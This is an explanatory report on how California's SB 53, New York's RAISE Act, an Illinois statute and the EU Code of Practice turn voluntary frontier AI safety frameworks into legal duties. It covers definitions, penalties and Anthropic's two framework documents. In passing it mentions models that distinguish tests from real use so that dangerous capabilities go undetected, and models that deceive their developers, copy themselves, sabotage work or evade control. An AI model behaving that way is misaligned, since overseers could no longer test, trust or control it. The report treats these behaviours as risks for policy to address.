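# What Legal Mandates Add to and Drop from Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks

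## What is a voluntary safety framework, and which laws now require one?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which the developer of a very capable AI model sets out how it will look for catastrophic risks in the model and respond to any it finds. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. For roughly two years afterwards, every framework was voluntary. Companies wrote their own, published them on their own websites, and could change or withdraw them at will. California, New York and Illinois have since passed statutes that require the largest developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union has arrived at something similar through a code of practice attached to its AI Act.

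Voluntary frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow much the same reasoning. The developer picks a few ways a model could do enormous harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for each one sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious. It then tests the model against these thresholds. If the model falls well short, work continues under ordinary precautions. If the model has crossed a threshold or is close to it, the developer has to put stronger safeguards in place. Some protect the model weights, the trained numerical parameters that would let anyone who copied them run the model. Others limit what users can get out of the model. The developer proceeds only if the safeguards are adequate; otherwise it holds back the release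 or, in the stricter frameworks, stops training.

OpenAI's framework, for example, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reproduces the relevant passages. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat. OpenAI commits to not deploying such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold when it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not it plans a release.

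This design appeals to developers because they do not have to prove today that a future model will be safe. They only have to say what they will do if tests reveal a dangerous capability. The design therefore depends on the tests detecting such capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

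### From Anthropic's first policy to Seoul

Anthropic's original policy (2023) borrowed its structure from the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms, and sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed some early signs of dangerous knowledge, but that knowledge was too unreliable to be of much use to an attacker. A model would count as ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic set the threshold for self-replication at a 50% aggregate success rate on a list of test tasks.

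Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures governed how the weights were stored, and for ASL-3 they had to make theft unlikely by non-state attackers and expensive even for states. Deployment measures governed use, and for ASL-3 they included intensive red-teaming, in which experts try to get the model to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also committed to pause if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet these requirements. It left the levels above ASL-3 undefined, an approach the policy compared to "building the airplane while flying it", but promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model.

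Anthropic credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, since renamed METR. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own frameworks. In May 2024, on the first day of a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies: most of the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

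The companies signed a general version of Anthropic's reasoning. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as held in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, commits each company to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company must set thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how safeguards will keep risks below them, and, in extreme cases, refrain from developing or deploying a model at all. The companies could change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly. No government took responsibility for checking compliance, and companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments in the same announcement and added that other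 regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

The promises led more companies to publish frameworks, but not every signatory did. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul, and the other two were Magic, a coding-model start-up, and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Emirati Technology Innovation Institute, were still missing from METR's list ten months after the summit in France.

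The twelve documents also differed in content. All of them described deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven dealt with securing the model weights. Only nine set capability thresholds, which is odd because this kind of framework is built around them. Eight gave conditions for halting development. Seven committed the company to tests that bring out a model's full abilities, without which a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety. Much of Cohere's framework addressed a different subject, including harms such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, which are real problems but much less severe than a pandemic.

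Companies also kept revising their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4 in 2026. Some revision is healthy in a field that changes this fast, but it meant that readers had to check which version was current and whether a particular promise was still in it.

### Three American statutes

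In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already made the creation, use and publication of frameworks "an industry best practice", but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency and protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to become mandatory, standardised and objective. New York's legislators later copied the finding almost word for word.

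When lawmakers think a practice is sound but unevenly adopted, they tend to require it without changing its substance, and California did roughly that. State Senator Scott Wiener's first, more demanding bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the bill met strong resistance from industry and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, which emphasized transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that advice. CSIS concludes more generally that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have passed.

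Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting design as "trust but verify", the title of their study for the Carnegie Endowment. The state trusts companies to devise their own risk management because they hold most of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that public bodies can check it.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must file their reports with California's Office of Emergency Services. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over violations, which carry civil penalties of up to $1 million each.

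New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with a text that closely follows California's, including its definitions. The rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York chose a different kind of regulator, a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office may issue rules, including ones that add to what developers must report or publish. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

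The third law is Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act follows the other two statutes on most points but also requires a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party, which neither of them does. Reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and penalties match New York's. Large developers must register with the agency from 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to submit to an audit begin on 1 January 2028.

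As of December 2026, California is the only American state whose framework requirement is in force. The federal government could still block it. A December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch national law overriding them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

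### Whom and what the American definitions cover

Most duties in the three statutes depend on a small set of shared definitions. The definitions below are California's. New York's differ only in punctuation, and Latham & Watkins finds the Illinois definitions materially identical.

A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500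 million in the preceding calendar year.

Only large frontier developers must have a framework. Smaller companies that train a frontier model mainly have to publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents.

*Catastrophic risk* is the most intricate of the definitions, and it matters most, because a mandated framework is by definition a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk and nothing else. As the California Legislature defines it, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from what a developer does with a frontier model, whether that is building, storing, using or deploying it. Those activities must threaten to contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and loss above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model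 has to be doing one of the following:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition also excludes risks from information that the public can already find, in substantially similar form, in a source other than a foundation model. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

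The words "other than a foundation model" in the exclusion for public information prevent a developer from arguing that its model adds no danger because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Anthropic had already ruled out that argument for itself in a footnote to its voluntary framework in 2023. It said it would measure risk against a baseline without other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom.

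The statutes cover smaller harms than Anthropic's first policy, which addressed thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused by an AI model". The statutory thresholds are harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and the model only has to contribute materially to that harm.

The statutes are in some ways narrower than voluntary frameworks in the kinds of harm they cover. The cyberattack clause applies only where no human meaningfully supervises the model, so it seems to exclude a criminal gang that uses a model as a tool and directs the attack step by step. Most voluntary frameworks do treat that kind of help as a risk. METR lists models that let malicious actors automate or enhance cyberattacks among the three most common threats the frameworks address. The statutes have no separate entry for another of the three, models that speed up AI research by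 automating it. The single-incident rule also excludes damage that builds up slowly, such as thousands of small frauds committed with the same model.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not have to cover the definition of "catastrophic risk".

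### The EU Code

Signing the EU Code is optional, but the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes the underlying duties mandatory. Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice a small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to an explanatory note from the European Commission, these companies' core duties are to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks.

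The Code is one accepted way of doing this. Independent experts drafted it, and it was published on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. Only the Safety and Security chapter concerns catastrophic harm, and it brings written frameworks into European law. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) explains that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. A provider that signs and adheres to the Code can therefore use it to show the regulator that it complies, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than it would otherwise have. A provider that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, has to demonstrate compliance through other means.

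Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta is not on the Commission's list, although it joined the Seoul commitments and has its own framework.

The EU AI Act's duties on the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. During that time, its AI Office only gathered information and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act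 Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These fines are for breaching the Act, as the Code has no penalties of its own.

SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a note from a British society for technology lawyers, says enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the EU's rules for certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still under negotiation, notes that the delay does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

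European law also covers more models and more kinds of harm than the American statutes. CSIS notes that the EU sets a lower computing threshold and lets the regulator designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is broader than catastrophic risk because it includes large-scale manipulation, violations of fundamental rights and disruption of infrastructure, with no minimum of 50 casualties.

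The four mandates stand as follows in December 2026.

| Mandate | Adopted | Who receives reports and who enforces | Framework duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025, rewritten March 2026 | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
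| Illinois Act | Signed July 2026 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | From 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU Code (optional route to compliance with the AI Act) | Published July 2025 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

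## How does a mandated framework differ on paper from a voluntary one?

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each one but decides what to say. Most of the subjects were already familiar from documents that companies had published voluntarily. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), an online copy of the provision, gives the full list.

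### The ten subjects

The table compares each subject with what METR found in twelve voluntary frameworks in December 2025. "Common" means that at least nine of the twelve covered the subject. "Patchy" means that only some did, or that they covered only part of it. "New" means that the subject is not one of the nine elements METR looked for, although a particular company may have mentioned it. The match is approximate because METR and the California Legislature grouped the subjects differently.

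| Subject in SB 53 | What voluntary frameworks usually said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework | No heading in METR's comparison | New |
| 2. Defining capability thresholds and assessing models against them | Nine set thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Common |
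| 3. Applying safeguards according to the results | All twelve described safeguards for deployed models | Common |
| 4. Reviewing the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Nine gave conditions for holding back a release; METR has no separate heading for internal use | Common for release, patchy for internal use |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and safeguards | All twelve described some oversight, but METR counts internal and external oversight together | Patchy |
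| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures | All twelve planned for updates; the disclosures are a creation of the statute | Common for updates, new for disclosures |
| 7. Securing unreleased model weights | Eleven had security measures | Common |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | No heading in METR's comparison | New |
| 9. Internal governance to make sure the company carries all this out | All twelve had accountability measures | Common |
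| 10. Managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight | Some considered models that deceive their developers or copy themselves | Patchy |

Only two subjects, standards and incidents, are entirely new, and a developer can address standards with little work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary company that has to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU Code. It cites the standards requirement for only one sentence, which says the company aims to meet or exceed the requirements of the Code and SB 53. The incident requirement takes more work, because SB 53 defines the incidents and separately requires developers to report them.

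The statutory list omits some things that were common in voluntary frameworks. Nine of the twelve companies METR reviewed said when or how often they would test their models, but SB 53 sets no schedule. It also does not require tests that bring out a model's full abilities, so a developer could cover all ten subjects and still test rarely or badly. The list also omits conditions for halting development.

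A fixed testing schedule lets outsiders see when a company misses a deadline. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. In the next version, it lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed testing.

The EU Code goes further than California's SB 53 on thresholds. The measure METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the Code, signatories must also base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its test results before a release, but doesn't specify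 what result should stop the release.

### "Approaches" in California, "handles" in New York

New York's legislators copied the ten subjects but changed the sentence that introduces them. The RAISE Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). The change in wording matters most when a developer does nothing about one of the subjects.

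A company could probably meet California's requirement to describe its approach to third-party assessment by writing, "We do not use third parties to assess our models." Another part of the same section supports this reading. It requires a large developer to summarise, with each new model, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and this company could truthfully answer "not at all". Illinois's act, by contrast, requires an outside audit.

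The same answer works less well for thresholds and safeguards. The statute refers to thresholds "used by" the developer and to safeguards that follow from the results of its assessments, and this wording seems to presuppose that both exist. A framework is by definition a set of protocols, so a court could reasonably conclude that a company that published ten refusals had no framework. The statute gives little guidance on cases between one refusal and ten.

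In New York, the bare sentence about third parties would fail for lack of detail. The word "handles" is also harder to satisfy by doing nothing, since people don't ordinarily say that someone who ignores a problem is handling it. But the company could write two pages on why it relies on its own staff, how it keeps them independent of the product teams and when it would reconsider. That would arguably be a detailed account of how it handles third-party assessment, even though no third party was involved. New York's wording clearly requires a fuller explanation, but it is much less clear that it requires different conduct. The new office in the Department of Financial Services could use its rulemaking power to ask for more.

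A developer subject to both laws has little reason to keep a vaguer document for California, so New York's wording will probably set the level of detail from January 2027. But the adherence duty discourages detail, because a developer must comply with whatever it writes, and each extra detail is one more commitment it could violate.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic has published both a mandated framework and a voluntary one, so the two can be compared. Its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) came out on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out a plan for complying with the law. Two months later, Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which remains voluntary.

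According to Anthropic's summary at its release, the FCF covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets out tiers for evaluating a model's capabilities in these areas and explains the company's approach to safeguards, weight security and safety incidents. By July 2026, the description on Anthropic's transparency hub also included harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, but it is one of four risks that METR's template, following the EU Code, always selects for assessment. Anthropic has signed the Code and uses the FCF for "other regulatory requirements" as well as SB 53, so it probably added manipulation with Europe in mind.

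Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is instead built around a table with three columns: a capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do when a model reaches it, and what Anthropic recommends that the whole industry do. One row covers models that could help a moderately resourced team with expert support make new chemical or biological weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. For these models, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is more demanding and would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale devised by the research institute RAND. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that this level would protect model weights from theft by state-level attackers.

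Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company held back while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It dropped its earlier commitment to pause for the same reason. Earlier versions of the policy presented some of the same measures as Anthropic's own commitments, so the new table shows much more clearly which measures the company thinks are necessary but does not promise to take.

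Two new publications accompany the table. The first is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching research projects on unusually strong information security and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

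The other publication is the Risk Report, which Anthropic promises every three to six months. It covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model. A Risk Report must also estimate the overall level of risk and explain whether, and why, Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund say that no other frontier company gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so readers still largely have to trust the company's account.

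#### Which document covers more?

The FCF covers more kinds of harm than RSP 3.0, whose thresholds deal with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from the RSP, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation. (Cyber operations had only been a capability under assessment in the RSP, never a full category.) The FCF covers all three of the removed risks. The main exception to its broader coverage is automated AI research, which has a threshold in the RSP but does not appear in Anthropic's list of the risks that the FCF covers.

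The frameworks differ partly in what they mean by "catastrophic risk". In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic says it uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. An AI-enabled attack that killed sixty people could meet SB 53's definition while falling far short of the RSP's.

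This matters particularly for cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. The RSP in force at the time had no threshold for cyberattacks, so such a threshold could not have required this decision. Anthropic's report on the model covers tests relating to both the RSP and the FCF, which suggests that a company can keep two documents without running two separate testing programmes.

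The RSP contains more promises about how Anthropic will respond to the risks. The following are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. SB 53 requires none of them, and Anthropic's public summaries of the FCF do not mention them.

- Anthropic will maintain or improve on its existing safeguards against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons.
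- It will obtain an outside review of a Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model if the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.
- It will commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures.
- It will share complete, unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees.
- If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes the lead is significant.
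- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, again delaying if necessary.

Some of these promises are weaker than they look. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which is very high. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models cross it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its previous fastest sustained rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. The promises about competitors also depend on knowing what those competitors are doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack this information.

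A voluntary promise can still attract scrutiny. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic said that when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it would publish a discussion of how the new model affected the report's analysis. A forum post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company did not do this on time for Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had made the same promise in the FCF, California's Attorney General could have investigated the alleged lapse as a possible violation of SB 53.

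#### Why keep both?

Anthropic says it wants the RSP to express what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. It also wants the policy to stay focused on the risks it considers most important rather than cover every legal obligation.

Keeping the Roadmap out of the FCF has another advantage that Anthropic does not mention. If it were included, its "ambitious" goals might become legal obligations, and the company would have a strong incentive to replace them with goals it was certain to meet. A separate policy is also easier to revise. Anthropic issued four updates to RSP 3.0 in under five months. In one it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In another it rewrote the automated-research threshold, which it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize".

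The disadvantage is that the more ambitious promises are not in the enforceable document. When Anthropic published the FCF, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments later. Under the two-document arrangement, the commitments in the FCF have that protection. Anthropic publicly explained its February 2026 changes to the RSP at some length, but if the statute's framework rules don't cover the RSP, it did so voluntarily.

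### Could the law reach the voluntary document too?

SB 53 may cover a document even if its developer calls it voluntary. The statute defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, and the definition fits the RSP fairly well. The RSP is a written set of procedures for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic introduces it as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". The RSP uses "catastrophic" more narrowly than the statute does, but this does little to exclude it, because an existential threat would also exceed the statutory minimum of 50 casualties. If the RSP is legally a frontier AI framework, Anthropic arguably has to comply with it, including its schedule for Risk Reports.

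SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework probably doesn't extend to a company's voluntary safety policies. The law requires a developer to write and comply with "a" framework that covers all ten subjects. Once a company has published one, nothing in the section clearly extends the duty to every other safety policy it writes. Anthropic's RSP is not meant to cover the whole list, and it says that separate documents will deal with legal requirements that go beyond it. There is also a practical argument for this reading, since making every voluntary promise enforceable would give companies good reason to stop making promises that go beyond the law.

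That reading leaves a loophole. A less scrupulous company could put all its demanding commitments in a "voluntary" policy, earn public credit for them, and comply only with a much thinner legal document. An enforcer could challenge this by citing the breadth of the definition and, in Anthropic's case, the company's own statement that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements". Even under that reading, the statute's ban on false statements applies to the RSP, because it covers anything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

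### One document or two at the other companies?

Just before SB 53 took effect, METR listed one voluntary framework for each of the other six large developers. The Future of Life Institute gives dates for four: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (version 1.1, July 2025), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025). The other two are Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework and Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. METR does not record whether each company planned to comply with SB 53 using its existing framework or to write a second one, so its comparison cannot show whether Anthropic's arrangement is typical.

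METR's template covers both California and Europe in a single document, with a key that marks which passages come from the EU Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. METR first wrote it with the Code in mind. It revised the template in November 2025, after California passed SB 53, and added, among other things, a section on reports about the risks of internal use. METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

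How much a company would have to add to its framework depends on the risks it already covered. In METR's summary of the six frameworks, Google DeepMind's and xAI's come closest to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, since both dealt with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Microsoft's included advanced autonomy, which overlaps with loss of control. OpenAI's tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while Amazon's covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Meta had the most to add. Its framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, so to use it in California, Meta would need to add radiological and nuclear weapons and the possibility that a model evades its developer's control.

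## What changes when a developer is legally bound to follow its own framework?

Under a voluntary framework, a developer that breaks a promise risks little beyond criticism. When Anthropic finished its 2024 evaluations three days late, no regulator was involved. That delay was trivial, but larger lapses, such as the Seoul signatories' missing frameworks, had no greater consequences. A company could also insist on its own reading of its promises, and nobody had the authority to overrule it.

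Consumer-protection statutes already prohibited deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised safety tests it never ran could in principle have faced a suit. The case would have had to rest on the deception, because failing to follow a safety policy was not in itself an offence.

### The duty to comply

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A developer can be fined for four failures, including failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. The New York State Senate bill contains the same duty and the same list of failures.

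When the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, the state enforces rules that the developer wrote. If two companies each release a model without an outside test for biological-weapons risk, and only one had promised that test in its framework, only that company has broken this requirement.

The duty to follow the framework also has no good-faith exception, although SB 53 has one for false statements. A developer that misses a step by honest mistake has still failed to comply, but it would presumably face a smaller fine.

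In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. New York's bill includes a clause that it creates no private right of action, meaning a right for individuals or organisations to sue over a violation. A campaign group that spots a breach can publish its evidence and ask the Attorney General to act, but the Attorney General does not have to.

Some employees gain protection when they report that a developer has broken its framework. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General that the company has violated the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Breaking the framework is now a violation, so a safety researcher who reports that the company skipped a test its framework requires can claim that protection. The New York bill has no equivalent section.

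Outsiders get some evidence too, because the summary a large developer publishes with each new model must include the steps it took to fulfil its framework. Readers can compare the summary with the framework and look for gaps, which is how a watchdog group arrived at the first public allegation under the law.

### What a skipped test could cost

A hypothetical developer has revenue just over $500 million, making it about the smallest company required to have a framework. Its framework commits it to testing for biological-weapons risk before every release, but the developer skips the test for one model.

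A developer that skips a test promised in a voluntary framework owes nothing. Under California's law, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would owe at most $1 million, or 0.2% of that revenue. It takes in that much in about eighteen hours, so if it expected the test to delay a profitable release by a week, it might save money by skipping the test and paying the fine. New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation, and $3 million, or 0.6% of revenue, for each later one. Both states can act on the same lapse because each act leaves duties under other laws intact. From 2028 Illinois could too, bringing the maximum for one skipped test to $3 million if it is the first violation in each state.

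Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets a much higher ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover. For this developer, 3% of turnover is $15 million, which is close to the €15 million figure. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million maximum is 0.002% of revenue.

But the European fine is for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, and breaking a framework does not automatically breach the Act. The Commission would have to show that without the test the developer did not meet the Act's own requirements to evaluate its models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company that had signed the EU Code would find this hard to rebut because it chose the Code to demonstrate compliance. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine.

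The American fines are small for the companies that pay them. The accompanying investigation, public lawsuit, and court finding that a company did not do what it had promised probably do more than the fine to deter companies from violating their frameworks.

### What counts as one violation?

The maximum also depends on how a court counts violations, which neither state's act settles. Suppose the same developer promised three tests before every release, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, then stopped all testing and released four models. A court could see one violation (the decision to stop), four (the releases) or twelve (the missed tests).

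| What the court counts | California maximum | New York maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One decision to stop testing | $1 million (0.2% of revenue) | $1 million (0.2%) |
| Four releases without tests | $4 million (0.8%) | $10 million (2%) |
| Twelve missed tests | $12 million (2.4%) | $34 million (6.8%) |

The New York figures depend on counting every violation after the first as "subsequent", even if the Attorney General brings them all in a single case. A developer would argue that the higher rate applies only to companies that reoffend after a court has penalised them.

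Counting violations by the day seems less likely, because New York's legislators set a daily fine elsewhere in the same bill but not for frameworks. That fine is $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a required disclosure statement.

Whether a court can find a violation depends on how the developer phrased its promise. A court can easily check "We will test every model for biological-weapons risk before release." It is harder to check "We will run the evaluations that our safety team considers appropriate," which a developer would break only if the team never considered the question or the company ignored its answer. Frameworks contain a lot of this discretionary language, some of it for good reason. Tests go out of date quickly, and a company that names a specific test today may be bound to run it next year even if it has become useless.

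Courts could reasonably read unclear promises strictly, because the developer wrote the document and could have made it clearer, and because SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. But courts are often reluctant to penalise conduct that a text did not clearly forbid. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring more precise frameworks, and Singer and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

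### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement of this kind arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level.

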